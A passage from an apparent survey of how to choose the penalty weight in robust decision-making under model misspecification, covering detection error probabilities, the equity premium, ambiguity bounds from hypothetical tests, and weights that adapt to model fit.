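The formula assumes that the simulations lie in a region where no two points are more than about 4.5 apart. A set with a radius of 8.90 therefore contains every distribution within that region. Increasing the number of simulations sixteenfold lowers the radius only to 5.11.

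The held-out figure needs care too, because it lies at the bottom of the range that Laplante and colleagues searched, and the best radius may be smaller still. Ordinary training also gave nearly correct coverage on this problem. On a predator-prey model with 2,048 simulations, test loss was lowest at a radius of 0.14, more than a hundred times the radius found here. A formula that depends only on the sample size and the number of dimensions would not predict such a difference.

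They also chose the radius that minimised miscalibration, a measure of how far the stated probabilities are from the actual frequencies, rather than the one that minimised average loss. On the predator-prey model, choosing by held-out loss gave more cautious distributions than choosing by miscalibration. Choosing by the error in 95% coverage also favoured large radii, because that error fell almost steadily as the radius grew. The choice of score can therefore matter as much as the decision to use held-out data, so it makes sense to settle on the score before the search.

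## Detection error probabilities as a guide to the weight

Held-out scoring suits a user who has many observations and expects the future to resemble them. An economist who models how households save over decades has a single history, perhaps fifty years of quarterly figures, and worries that the model is slightly wrong throughout. *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk* (Anderson, Hansen and Sargent, 2003) proposes that such a decision maker should be cautious only about models that are hard to distinguish from the nominal one with the available data. If a statistical test on those data would almost certainly distinguish the worst-case model from the nominal one, the penalty weight δ is too large. *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* (Hansen and Sargent, 2010) recommends the same check on how much caution is plausible.

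### The test and its two errors

Suppose a statistician knows that either the nominal model P or the worst-case model Q produced n observations, and picks the model that gives the data the higher likelihood. This likelihood-ratio test can err by picking Q when P is true or P when Q is true. The detection error probability is the average of the probabilities of these two errors. It is 50% when the models coincide, and it falls towards zero as the models move apart or as n grows.

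In the stake example with Y normal, a weight of 0.1 gives a stake of 0.714, and the mean of Y in the worst-case model is also 0.714 instead of 1. The standard deviation is 2 in both models, so the statistician chooses between them by checking whether the observed average is above or below the midpoint of the two means, 0.857. With 100 observations, the standard error of the average is 0.2. The average then falls below the midpoint 24% of the time if the true mean is 1, and above it 24% of the time if the true mean is 0.714, so the detection error probability is 24%.

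Anderson and colleagues also use a formula that needs only the nominal model. If L is the likelihood of the data under Q divided by their likelihood under P, the detection error probability is

½ E_P[min(L, 1)].

This works because weighting outcomes by L converts probabilities under P into probabilities under Q. The chance of missing Q when it is true is then the average of L over all samples drawn from P, with L counted as zero in samples where it is 1 or more.

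### From a target to a weight

Hansen, Sargent and Wang (2002), in *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing with Filtering*, set the detection error probability to a reasonable number and then look for the weight that produces it. The search goes as follows:

1. Choose a weight δ and solve the penalised problem.
2. Compute the worst-case model for that decision, which is the nominal model tilted towards low payoffs.
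3. Simulate a data set as long as the real one from the nominal model, and record whether the worst-case model has the higher likelihood. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Do the same with data sets from the worst-case model, and record whether the nominal model has the higher likelihood.
5. Average the two error rates.
6. If the average is above the target, often 10% or 20%, raise δ. If it is below, lower δ. Then return to step 1.

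Hansen and colleagues ran 20,000 simulations, each as long as the 1970 to 1996 record of US consumption and investment behind their estimates. When a decision affects what happens later, as saving does, the simulations from both the nominal and worst-case models use the robust decision. When the nominal model puts probability 1/n on each of the n data points, the worst-case model puts probability qᵢ on point i. Steps 3 and 4 then draw n points with replacement, using the probabilities 1/n and qᵢ respectively. The logarithm of L for a drawn sample is the sum of ln(nqᵢ) over its points.

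A bettor with 100 observations and a target detection error probability of 10% might first try δ = 0.1, which gives 24%, then 0.5, which gives 4.8%, and then 0.25, which gives 10.6%. The search ends at δ = 0.263, where the stake is 0.49.

### The normal case

When the worst-case model shifts the mean of a normal variable and leaves its variance alone, no simulation is necessary. Let ρ be the relative entropy per observation. Under either model, the log-likelihood ratio in favour of the true model is normal with mean nρ and variance 2nρ. The statistician makes a mistake when this ratio is negative, which means that it has fallen √(2ρn)/2 standard deviations below its mean. The detection error probability is therefore

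Φ(−√(2ρn)/2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A target of 10% gives 2ρ ≈ 6.57/n, and a target of 20% gives 2ρ ≈ 2.83/n. The radius that bounds the expected payoff of one decision with 95% confidence has 2ρ = 3.84/n, so it matches a detection error of about 16%.

The table gives the stakes and weights for data with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. The second column shows the two-sided confidence interval for the expected payoff that has the same radius.

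| Detection error | Matching confidence level | Radius times n | Stake at n = 100 | δ at n = 100 | δ at n = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 39% | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.028 | 0.013 |
| 30% | 71% | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.066 | 0.029 |
| 20% | 91% | 1.42 | 0.66 | 0.127 | 0.051 |
| 16% | 95% | 1.92 | 0.61 | 0.161 | 0.061 |
| 10% | 99% | 3.28 | 0.49 | 0.263 | 0.086 |
| 5% | 99.9% | 5.41 | 0.34 | 0.481 | 0.123 |

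A detection error of 10% calls for a larger weight than a 95% confidence level does, although it sounds less strict. In the normal case the detection rule is equivalent to a confidence interval for the mean, so the weight also shrinks as 1/√n in large samples.

If the data match the truth, a 10% target lowers the bettor's expected payoff by about 13/n and a 20% target by about 5.7/n, compared with an average loss of 2/n from sampling error. With 26 observations or fewer, the bettor cannot reach a 10% target, because every finite weight implies a radius below 0.125. A user who follows the algorithm would keep raising δ, and the stake would shrink toward zero.

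For the industry portfolio of Gotoh and colleagues, the rough conversion in the section on the frontier gives a weight of about 14 for the 95% bound on the payoff. The same conversion gives a weight of about 12 for a detection error of 20% and about 18 for an error of 10%. The weights of 2 to 5 that they considered reasonable correspond to detection errors of roughly 35% to 45%, well above the usual targets.

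In the continuous-time models that Anderson and colleagues study, the exact probability is often hard to compute, so they use an upper bound due to Herman Chernoff. In the normal case the bound is ½ exp(−nρ/4). For 200 quarters and a shift in the mean of 0.1 standard deviations, the bound is 39% and the exact probability is 24%. If a user sets the bound to 10% and treats it as the exact probability, the true detection error probability is 3.6%, and the user is more cautious than intended.

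### Doubt about consumption growth

The best-known use of the rule concerns the equity premium puzzle. Shares have long earned much more than safe assets, and ordinary risk aversion explains little of the gap because total consumption varies little from quarter to quarter. In 2000 Thomas Tallarini matched the data with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of about 50. Robert Lucas objected that no one had found such high values in portfolio choices, insurance deductibles or the wages of people with risky earnings.

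Barillas, Hansen and Sargent (2009), in *Doubts or Variability?*, interpret Tallarini's risk-aversion coefficient as doubt. Their consumer has logarithmic utility (a relative risk aversion of 1) and applies a relative-entropy penalty to models of consumption growth. The penalty weight acts as extra risk aversion, so each value of Tallarini's coefficient corresponds to a weight. Each weight has a detection error probability, which can be used to judge whether the implied doubt is reasonable.

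QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, a lecture with code that reproduces the analysis, uses 235 quarters of US data. Consumption grows by 0.495% a quarter on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5%, and growth is independent across quarters. The worst-case model lowers average growth. Lowering it by 0.1 standard deviations, for example, adds about 0.1 to the highest ratio of expected excess return to standard deviation that the consumer's preferences can support. For shares, the observed ratio is 0.25 a quarter. The table uses the lecture's formulas.

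| Detection error | Worst-case growth per year | Risk aversion with the same effect | Share of the observed ratio explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no doubt) | 1.98% | 1 | 2% |
| 20% | 1.76% | 23 | 45% |
| 10% | 1.65% | 34 | 68% |
| 5% | 1.55% | 44 | 87% |
| 3% | 1.49% | 50 | 100% |

At a detection error probability of 10%, the consumer guards against growth a third of a percentage point a year lower than estimated. This modest doubt has the same effect as a risk aversion of 34. If growth really were that much lower, consumption would be 18% lower after sixty years. QuantEcon calculates that, at this level of doubt, the consumer would value removing the known variability of consumption at only 0.25% of consumption, and removing the doubt at 8.7%.

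Modest doubt does not explain the whole premium, though. The model matches the observed ratio only when the detection error falls to 3%, meaning that a statistician with 59 years of data would pick the right model 97 times in 100. Barillas and colleagues conclude that plausible detection errors bring the model close to the data. Anderson and colleagues reach a similar view in their own examples, where robustness accounts for a substantial part of the premium but not all of it.

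### Choosing the two errors separately

Balter and Pelsser (2015), in *Quantifying Ambiguity Bounds Through Hypothetical Statistical Testing*, object that the algorithm has the user solve the problem, inspect the worst-case model and then revise the weight, so the result applies only to that problem. They instead define the ambiguity set before there is any decision to solve for. A model belongs to the set if a test could not tell it from the nominal model with enough power, where power is the chance of detecting the alternative when it is true.

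Let a be the accepted chance of rejecting the nominal model when it is true, known as a type I error. Let b be the accepted chance of keeping the nominal model when the alternative is true, a type II error. For a variable with continuous random fluctuations, such as the logarithm of a share price, let k be the largest allowed shift in its average change per year, measured in annual standard deviations. After T years, the test has power 1 − b when

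k = (Φ⁻¹(1 − b) − Φ⁻¹(a))/√T,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The common choices of 5% for a and 20% for b give k = 2.48/√T and a relative entropy of 3.08 over the whole T years.

If a and b are equal, this formula is the same as the one for the detection error probability. For the set with a = 5% and b = 20%, a test with equal error rates would have a detection error probability of 10.7%, so the set is close to the one from a 10% target. If b is 50%, the formula reduces to an ordinary one-sided confidence bound.

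Balter and Pelsser also let the shift change over time and respond to events, as long as it never exceeds k in size. They prove that none of these models is easier to tell from the nominal one than a constant shift of k, so the single formula covers models with quite different distributions.

Their portfolio example shows how much the matching weight can vary for the same set. An investor with a relative risk aversion of 3 can hold shares with a volatility of 16%, and T is 100 years. If the expected excess return is 6%, concern about the models in the set cuts the fraction of wealth in shares from 78% to 26%. If the expected excess return is 4%, the same set cuts it from 52% to 0.4%. Maenhout's version of the penalty adds a number to the investor's risk aversion, and the matching numbers are 5.9 in the first case and 372 in the second. The second is so large because the worst-case excess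 return is almost zero, so only an enormous risk aversion would produce such a small holding.

They also use the formula to check Maenhout's calibration, which splits a total risk aversion of 21 into 7 for risk and 14 for doubt. The worst-case excess return is then about 2.1% a year, a third of the estimated 6.3%. Over 100 years, a test with a type I error of 5% would detect the difference with a power of 73%, which corresponds to a detection error of 13%. By that standard the calibration is within the usual range, despite the large gap between the two returns.

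### One weight, different detection errors

A weight that gives an acceptable detection error in one problem may not do so in another. QuantEcon compares a model in which consumption shocks are permanent with one in which consumption returns to a trend, closing about 2% of the remaining gap each quarter. The weight that gives a detection error of 10% in the model with permanent shocks gives 40% in the model with a trend. Shocks that fade hurt the consumer less, so with the same penalty per unit of relative entropy, the worst-case model stays closer to the reference model. The weight has to be five times as large to bring the detection error in the trend model down to 10%.

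This suggests comparing problems at the same detection error and letting the weight differ. Barillas and colleagues find that the two consumption models then imply virtually identical asset prices. By the lecture's formulas, both need a detection error of 3% to match the observed return ratio, although the equivalent risk aversion is 50 in one and about 245 in the other. The lecture also quotes Tallarini's figure of about 75 for the trend model, which does not agree with the lecture's formulas. Anderson and colleagues find that in other models too, for small shifts, the detection error that goes with a given price of uncertainty hardly depends on the details of the economy.

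Whether the weight should differ between environments depends on what it measures. Anderson and colleagues point out that risk aversion should presumably stay fixed when the environment changes, while a weight that represents doubt should change with how hard errors are to detect. In the normal case, the detection rule fixes the radius, so it adjusts δ automatically when the payoff scale changes.

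Comparing detection errors becomes less reliable when the models differ in complexity. Hansen and colleagues compare consumers who observe two components of their income separately with consumers who observe only the total and must estimate the components. At one of the larger weights they consider, the detection error is 26% for consumers who see both components and 15% for those who see only the total. When they match the detection errors, most of the difference in asset prices between the two cases disappears. They are reluctant to accept this result because the test compares the nominal model with one known alternative, whereas a statistician facing many possible alternatives would find the wrong model harder to identify. Allowing for this would justify a larger weight.

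A single detection error probability also cannot determine several weights. *Robust portfolio optimization with multi-factor stochastic volatility* (2019) gives an investor separate weights for doubt about share prices and for doubt about the factors that drive their volatility, and reports that raising any of these weights lowers the detection error probability, but at different rates. Many combinations of weights therefore give a probability of 10%, and the investor needs some other reason to pick one. Hansen and Sargent (2011), in *Robustness and Ambiguity in Continuous Time*, use detection calculations to decide how much of the total relative entropy should come from doubt about hidden states.

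### The target and the length of the record

No one has derived the 10% or 20% target from the cost of mistakes. At n = 100, moving from 20% to 10% cuts the bettor's stake from 0.66 to 0.49 and the expected payoff from 0.44 to 0.37. In the consumption example, the same change raises the equivalent risk aversion from 23 to 34. Anderson and colleagues concede that the test is "too simple". It compares only two models, treats them as equally likely at the start, counts both mistakes as equally bad and forces a choice after a fixed amount of data. They defend it as a way to limit how much caution is reasonable, which is a weaker aim than choosing the best amount.

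The analyst must also choose the length of the record. Anderson and colleagues use 200 quarters and note that 600 months would have served as well. Splitting each quarter into months triples n and divides the relative entropy per observation by three, so the detection error stays the same. More frequent readings of the same period quickly reveal volatility, but learning about an average growth rate requires a longer period. The worst-case models in their continuous-time setting therefore change the average drift and the frequency and size of jumps, but leave ordinary volatility unchanged.

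A long record leads to a small weight, although it cannot show whether the market will change next year. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) demonstrates a related problem for policies trained in a simulator, with hedging under uncertain volatility as the example. If uncertainty about the volatility fades during each simulated run, the trained policy specialises in the volatility it has encountered and performs worse when the volatility later changes. The paper recommends letting uncertainty vary with the state of the system but not decline just because time has passed.

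Balter and Pelsser define T as the future period over which the investor expects no structural break, which avoids relying on past data. The longer this period, the smaller the set. This definition matches the concern better, but in their portfolio example it leads to extreme caution. With an excess return of 6% and a volatility of 16%, an investor who trusts the model for less than about 44 years should hold no shares. Many people do hold shares, though few trust any model of the stock market for that long.

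A short future record makes almost every alternative hard to distinguish from the nominal model. After five years of returns, a statistician could not reliably tell an average excess return of 6% from one of −6%, but that is little reason to plan for −6%. If past evidence about the average return enters the calculation only through the nominal model, the investor discards the information it contains about how accurate that model is.

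### Whether a model that is hard to detect deserves caution

The rule assumes that an alternative matters if data could not rule it out, but this applies equally to alternatives that are better than the nominal model. With 100 observations, a mean of 1.51 is as hard to tell from 1 as a mean of 0.49. A bettor who considered the two equally likely would stake 1, since losses from staking too much and too little are symmetric in this example. The detection error therefore determines how far the worst case may be from the nominal model, but preparing for worse alternatives requires a separate reason, such as the need for a guaranteed minimum payoff.

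A worst-case model that is hard to detect can also be implausible given the observed data. The detection error averages over the samples that might have arisen, whereas the decision maker already has a sample and has usually fitted the nominal model to it. If 100 observed returns average exactly 1, the likelihood ratio in favour of a mean of 1 over the worst-case mean is 4 to 1 at the 20% target, 27 to 1 at the 10% target, and about 1,200 to 1 at the 3% detection error that matches the equity premium. In the last case, a consumer who started with equal confidence in both models would now give the worst-case model a probability below one in a thousand, but would still act as if it were true.

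QuantEcon argues that the worst-case growth rates stay within or very near two standard errors of the estimate when the detection error is between 5% and 20%. That is true at 20%, where the shift is 1.7 standard errors, but the shift rises to 2.6 at 10% and 3.3 at 5%, which most statisticians would consider strong evidence against the worst case. The argument supports some doubt about average growth, but not as much as the full premium requires.

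Anderson and colleagues reply to the general objection by comparing their consumer with the usual one in economics. Modellers usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people know the true model, and justify this by supposing that an infinite history has ruled out every wrong model. Real people have finite histories. Excluding only the models that a finite history would rule out is a natural extension of the same reasoning, and the standard assumption of no doubt at all is harder to defend. This is a persuasive argument against δ = 0 in models of human behaviour. It gives a shop or an investor less guidance, because passing a weak test is not a reason to expect a model to be true.

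The other common objection is that people should learn instead of remaining cautious. Anderson and colleagues answer that learning takes too long to be worth the wait. In the consumption example, 235 quarters of data give a detection error probability of 10%, and reducing it to 1% would take 774 quarters, or another 135 years. At the lecture's discount rate, a consumer values utility 135 years from now at only 7% of utility today. However, the argument doesn't require the weight to stay constant, so someone who learns slowly can still lower it a little as evidence arrives.

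Learning also affects which errors are dangerous. A bettor who stakes every day will notice within a few weeks if the mean of Y suddenly drops to −1 and can stop, so an easily detected change does limited damage. A firm that builds a power station cannot reverse the decision when the evidence arrives, so it may need to guard against a model that would be obvious after ten years of operation. The detection rule would exclude that model if a similar past record did not support it. The rule fits best when decisions are repeated and reversible, the feared error has been present throughout the record, and the user wants an upper limit on δ.

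## Weights that change with how well the model fits

The coverage, held-out and detection rules all let δ shrink as observations accumulate, so a bettor with a million observations and a flawed model ends up with almost no caution. Bayesian learning has the same problem. Hashidate (2026) notes in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* that when every candidate model is wrong, a learner's beliefs settle on the model closest to the truth, so any caution that came from uncertainty about which model is right disappears. A constant radius keeps some caution, but it is the same whether the model fits perfectly or badly. The weight could instead depend on how badly the model has fitted so far.

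### A weight based on unexplained evidence

Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, studies an agent who makes the same kind of choice repeatedly and holds several models of what each action leads to. The agent updates beliefs about the models by Bayes' rule but fears that all of them are wrong. To value an action, the agent solves the penalised problem once for each model q and averages the results, using the current beliefs μ(q) as weights:

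Σ μ(q) × min over p of { E_p[f] + (1/δ) D(p|q) }.

After n rounds, the penalty weight is

δ = ln(A/M)/(cn).

Here M is the highest likelihood that any of the agent's models gives to the past observations, A is the highest likelihood under a much larger set of alternatives, and c is a positive constant. The log-likelihood ratio ln(A/M) is zero when the best model fits as well as any alternative, and it grows with the evidence against the models. With finitely many outcomes, the larger set can contain every distribution. For continuous outcomes, Lanzani restricts it to continuous densities, because a distribution concentrated on the observed values fits infinitely better than any density.

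Lanzani's coin example shows why it helps to change the weight with how well the model fits. A coin lands heads 60% of the time. In each round, the agent bets 1 on heads or tails, or stays out and gets 0. The agent considers only two models, in which the chance of heads is 0.9 or 0.4. The 0.4 model is closer to the truth, so a Bayesian who trusts the models becomes sure of it and bets on tails, expecting to win 0.2 per round but losing 0.2 on average.

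Under the formula, the log-likelihood ratio grows by about 0.081 per round, which is the relative entropy of the true coin from the 0.4 model. With c = 0.1, δ settles at 0.81. The bet on tails is worth taking only when δ is below 0.41, so the agent declines it. If the coin's true chance of heads were 0.4, the log-likelihood ratio would stay near 0.5 on average however many rounds were played, and δ would be about 0.05 after 100 rounds and 0.0005 after 10,000.

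### How the scaling decides the long run

Dividing by n keeps the weight between zero and infinity when the models are wrong. The table compares dividing by n with a slower and a faster reaction to the same evidence, again with c = 0.1. Both columns of weights are for a true chance of heads of 0.6.

| Weight | After 100 rounds | After 10,000 rounds | Long-run choice if heads has probability 0.6 | Long-run choice if heads has probability 0.41 |
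|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln(A/M)/(cn√n) | 0.08 | 0.008 | Tails, losing 0.2 | Tails, earning 0.18 |
| ln(A/M)/(cn) | 0.81 | 0.81 | Out | Tails, earning 0.18 |
| ln(A/M)/(c√n) | 8.1 | 81 | Out | Out |

Lanzani proves the general version for an agent whose behaviour settles on one action that the models describe wrongly:

- If the weight grows more slowly than the average log-likelihood ratio, the agent ends up maximising expected utility under the best-fitting models. Lanzani calls this agent lenient, because it attributes too much unexplained evidence to chance.
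- If the weight is proportional to the average ratio, the agent ends up with a robust objective around the best-fitting models. Its weight is D/c, where D is the relative entropy of the truth from those models.
- If the weight grows faster, the agent ends up judging each action by its worst case over every distribution that the models do not rule out entirely. People who expect small samples to match the true frequencies closely behave like this.

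Two requirements single out the proportional rule. The agent's long-run average payoff should never be more than slightly below what the safest action guarantees, even if the models are wrong. When one of the models is nearly right, it should also be close to the best attainable payoff. Lanzani shows that for any tolerance some value of c meets both, provided the same model fits best whatever the agent does. In some decision problems, no faster or slower rule meets both. In the table, the lenient rule fails the first requirement and the demanding rule fails the second.

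### What the constant c means

The scaling leaves c free, and Lanzani does not offer one value for all problems. However, c limits how far the chosen action's true expected payoff can fall below the penalised value of the safest action. The penalised value of an action is a minimum over models, so it cannot exceed the action's true expected payoff plus D/δ, which equals c when δ = D/c. The agent chooses an action only if its penalised value is at least as high as that of the safest one.

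The constant c is the largest average loss, relative to the safe option, that the user will accept from a wrong model. In the coin example, the bet on tails loses 0.2 per round, and the agent abandons it exactly when c is below 0.2. The constant is measured in units of payoff, so converting dollars to cents multiplies it by 100. It may be easier to choose than δ, because a shop can say how much it could afford to lose through a bad model.

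However, the rule responds to any misfit, including misfit that doesn't affect the best decision. Suppose the bettor in the stake example models returns as normal with a standard deviation of 2, but the true value is 3. The relative entropy is 0.22 per observation, so with c = 0.1 the weight is 2.2 and the stake is 0.10. The best stake is still 1, because it depends only on the mean. The bettor earns 0.10 per round instead of 0.50.

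The weight also cannot reflect a change after the last observation. If the nominal model is the empirical distribution, the weight is zero, because nothing fits the data better. The rule is useful for people who use a simple parametric model and have a long enough record to see where the model fails.

More caution can reduce the underlying mistake or make it worse. Lanzani shows that caution reduces the error of taxpayers who treat a progressive tax schedule as linear and therefore work too much. Field evidence fits this, since about 40% of people hold beliefs that match the linear shortcut but 20% fewer act on it. But a buyer who does not realise that sellers with better goods ask higher prices already bids too little, and caution lowers the bid further.

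### Why behaviour can cycle

When the models describe one action well and another badly, the weight depends on what the agent has been doing. Suppose the agent in the coin example sees the coin only when betting, and staying out produces nothing for the models to explain. The log-likelihood ratio then grows only in rounds with a bet, while n grows in every round. If the agent has bet in a share s of the rounds, the weight is 0.81s. The agent bets when the weight is below 0.41 and stays out when it is above, so s settles at one half. The average loss is 0.1 per round, equal to c.

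Lanzani applies this to monetary policy. A central bank chooses between an aggressive and a conservative policy, and its model misses the fact that the aggressive policy makes inflation more variable. The model explains the data well under the conservative policy, so the bank becomes less concerned that the model is wrong and switches to the aggressive one. The model then forecasts poorly, the bank's concern rises, and it switches back. For small c, no single policy is stable, but the share of time spent on each can still converge. The bank spends more time on the aggressive policy when inflation does more to reduce unemployment.

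Lanzani argues that the agent has little reason to break such a cycle, since near the limit it is almost indifferent between the actions. Fudenberg and Mudekereza (2026), in *Complexity and Misspecification*, consider the cycles harmful and give the example of a central bank that loses credibility by repeatedly switching between a fixed and a managed exchange rate. They add a second penalty that concentrates the worst-case model on few outcomes. In a choice between one safe and one risky action, the cycle disappears if this second penalty is large enough.

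The cycle in the coin example arises because quiet rounds dilute the evidence against the betting model. Keeping a separate weight for each action would prevent the cycle, but the agent would then never return to an abandoned action, even if conditions changed.

The weight can also rise after good news. *Motivating Innovation with Misspecified Contracts* (Mudekereza, 2026) applies the same criterion to a researcher who follows a manager's plan. An early success that the plan's models cannot explain raises the researcher's expectations but also their doubt about every model. If the doubt grows enough, no contract can persuade the researcher to continue. A run of unexpectedly high returns would likewise raise a bettor's δ, because the likelihood ratio measures how surprising the returns are, whether they are good or bad.

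### When the size of the error is unknown

Lanzani's agent estimates how wrong the models are. *Adapting to Misspecification* (Armstrong, Kline and Sun, 2024) studies a related problem in which the error can be estimated only roughly from the data. A researcher has two estimates of the same number. The unrestricted estimate is unbiased but noisy, and the restricted one is more precise but relies on an assumption that may be false, which gives it an unknown bias. A researcher who knew a limit on the bias could combine the two to minimise the largest possible mean squared error. Armstrong and colleagues look for the estimator that keeps this error as close as possible to the informed researcher's, measured by the largest ratio between the two errors over all possible limits.

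The exact solution requires a lookup table, but a simple rule comes close:

1. Subtract the unrestricted estimate from the restricted one, and compute the standard error of the difference. If the restricted estimate is efficient when its assumption holds, the squared standard error is the difference between the two estimates' variances.
2. Find the threshold, which is roughly 0.45 − 0.24 ln(v), where v is the restricted estimate's variance divided by the unrestricted one's.
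3. If the estimates differ by less than the threshold number of standard errors, use the restricted estimate.
4. Otherwise, move the unrestricted estimate towards the restricted one by that number of standard errors.

Their main application estimates the effect of newspapers on voter turnout in US presidential elections from 1868 to 1928. A standard regression gives 0.26 percentage points per additional newspaper, with a standard error of 0.09, but is biased if the effect varies between places and periods. An estimator that allows for such variation gives 0.43, with a standard error of 0.14, and the rule gives 0.36. The table shows how far each method's mean squared error can rise above that of the informed researcher.

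| Method | Estimate | Largest excess over the informed researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted estimate | 0.43 | 145% |
| Restricted estimate | 0.26 | Unlimited |
| Restricted estimate unless a 5% test rejects it | 0.24 | 134% |
| Best adaptive estimator | 0.36 | 44% |
| Simple threshold rule | 0.36 | 46% |

(The test-based figure is 0.24 because it uses a slightly more efficient version of the restricted estimate.)

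The stake example fits this framework, because the best stake equals the mean of Y and the payoff lost is half the squared error in the stake. Suppose 25 recent returns average 0.5, and the full record of 61 returns averages 1 but may be out of date. The ratio of variances is 25/61, or 0.41, as in the newspaper study, so the threshold is again 0.64. The standard error of the difference is 0.31, and the stake is 0.5 + 0.64 × 0.31 = 0.70. However much the older data have drifted, the bettor's average loss is at most 46% above that of someone who knew the limit on the drift. The aim here differs from robustness, since the adjustment raises the stake above what the trusted recent returns suggest.

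The guarantee weakens when the restricted estimate is much more precise than the unrestricted one. In a study of earnings and schooling, an ordinary regression (the restricted estimate) gives a return of 7.1% per year of school, with a standard error of 0.03 percentage points. A method that avoids bias from differences in ability (the unrestricted estimate) gives 10.2%, with a standard error of 2.4 points. The adaptive estimate is 7.1%, but its error can be almost six times that of the informed researcher, and Armstrong and colleagues doubt that sceptics would accept this. Limiting the worst-case error to 50% above that of the unrestricted estimate raises the adaptive estimate to 8.0%.

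Adapting the weight also cannot much shorten a confidence interval that is valid for every possible bias. Even when the bias is zero, such an interval must be about as long on average as the one from the unrestricted estimate. A bettor who wants a guaranteed floor on the payoff must therefore base it on the 25 recent returns.

*Misspecification-Averse Estimation* applies the same ratio to an unknown penalty weight. In one example, where the robust estimator has twice the variance of the efficient one, simple threshold rules have a penalised risk at most about 50% above the lowest attainable at each weight, without requiring a choice of δ. Much more flexible rules do only slightly better.

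### Separate weights for the model and the prior

Lanzani's agent doubts each model but trusts the beliefs used to average over them. Someone could doubt both. Let δₘ be the weight for doubt about each model and δₚ the weight for doubt about the prior, meaning the probabilities attached to the models. The agent first computes a robust value for each model q,

v(q) = −(1/δₘ) ln E_q[exp(−δₘf)],

and then combines these values in the same way:

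−(1/δₚ) ln Σ μ(q) exp(−δₚ v(q)).

Lanzani's criterion is the limiting case δₚ = 0. If the two weights both equal δ, then exp(−δ v(q)) equals E_q[exp(−δf)]. The sum becomes an expectation under the average model, and the expression reduces to the exponential formula with one weight.

Hansen and Sargent noticed this simplification in 2007. Hashidate proves that equality is also necessary for the two penalties to combine into one. When the weights differ, the agent behaves, for small payoffs, as if the weight were

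(1 − R)δₘ + Rδₚ,

where R is the share of the payoff's variance that comes from disagreement among the models about its mean. Because R varies from one decision to another, in general no single weight and nominal model can represent the agent.

In Hashidate's example, an investor trusts two forecasts equally. One gives boom, normal and crash probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the other gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A claim that pays 1 in a normal year has R = 0, because both forecasts give a normal year the same probability, while a claim that pays 1 in a boom has R = 0.099. With δₘ = 1 and δₚ = 1/3, the investor applies a weight of 1 to the first claim and 0.94 to the second.

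The difference can be much larger for decisions with long horizons. Suppose the bettor has 100 observations, knows that the standard deviation of Y is 2, and represents uncertainty about its mean with a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2. The bettor must fix one stake for the next N bets and cares about the total payoff. The variance from individual returns is proportional to N, and the variance from not knowing the mean is proportional to N², so R = N/(N + 100). The stake is 1/(1 + 4(δₘ + δₚN/100)). The table uses δₘ = 0.05 and δₚ = 0.25.

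| Future bets N | R | Effective weight | Stake | Stake if the user carries over 0.052 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.052 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 20% | 0.09 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| 400 | 80% | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.49 |

An analyst who inferred δ = 0.052 from the bettor's single bets and applied it to a commitment of 400 bets would recommend a stake more than twice as large as the bettor wants. A quoted δ is therefore incomplete without a description of the decision it came from, including how much of the risk came from disagreement among models. Two choices with different R are enough to recover both weights. In the table, the effective weights of 0.052 and 0.15 imply δₘ = 0.05 and δₚ = 0.25.

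Separate weights also ease the conflict between sampling error and misspecification. For a single bet after n observations, the stake is 1/(1 + 4(δₘ + δₚ/n)). With δₚ fixed, the term for doubt about the mean, δₚ/n, shrinks as 1/n, while the term for doubt about the model, δₘ, stays constant. With δₘ = 0 and δₚ = 1, the stake is the same as under the payoff-maximising weight of 1/n in the section on held-out performance.

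Setting the weights equal is convenient, and Hashidate notes that applied work often does so implicitly by applying one penalty to the average model. Disagreement among the models then no longer matters. For example, a coin known to be fair and a coin equally likely to favour heads or tails by the same margin have the same average model, so the agent values a bet on either identically. But the two penalties represent different concerns, and an investor may have good reason to distrust both forecasts and little reason to distrust the weights placed on them, or the reverse.

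### The form of the penalty

A single number also does not show which departures the penalty allows or how it penalizes them. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* links each form of penalty to a condition on choices, which a user can accept or reject directly. A fixed ambiguity set corresponds to the condition that a choice between two options should not change if, with some probability, both are replaced by the same constant payoff. The relative-entropy penalty violates this condition. At δ = 0.2, a stake of 1 on normal Y is worth 0.1, so the bettor prefers a sure 0.15. But if the choice counts only one time in ten and pays nothing otherwise, and the bettor averages over that chance before applying the penalty, the stake is worth 0.046 and the sure payoff 0.015, so the bettor prefers the stake. Someone who finds this reversal unreasonable should use a fixed radius.

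The penalty instead satisfies the sure-thing principle. In estimation, a researcher who runs a preliminary test can therefore choose the estimator to use if the test passes without considering what to do if it fails.

Combining a hard constraint with a penalty suits people who trust part of their model. Suppose two teams run an experiment and the researcher trusts only the first. A constraint alone can hold the first team's data to the model and leave the second team's free, but then invented data from the second team count as no less plausible than data from a careful trial. The combined form still holds the first team's data to the model, and it penalizes larger departures in the second team's data more heavily.

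This choice can matter more than δ. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* shows that, for large samples and squared-error loss, maximum likelihood is the best estimator at every weight if the researcher trusts all parts of the model equally. Greater doubt then raises the reported risk but does not change the estimate. The weight affects the estimate only when the researcher specifies sample averages whose mean and variability the misspecification cannot alter. The best estimator then adjusts the maximum likelihood estimate according to how far those averages are from the model's predictions.

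The effect of a constant weight also depends on whether the penalty applies to the whole sample or to a single observation. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* penalizes divergence over the whole sample and measures losses relative to sampling error, with a weight that does not change with n. For independent observations, the total divergence is n times the divergence per observation. A worst case with a fixed total therefore diverges from the model by an amount proportional to 1/n per observation, so it is about as hard to detect in a large sample as in a small one. The constant weight thus guards against smaller errors as n grows, much like the shrinking radii of the coverage rules. Lanzani's penalty applies to the outcome of a single round, so when the weight settles at a constant, the size of the error it guards against does too.
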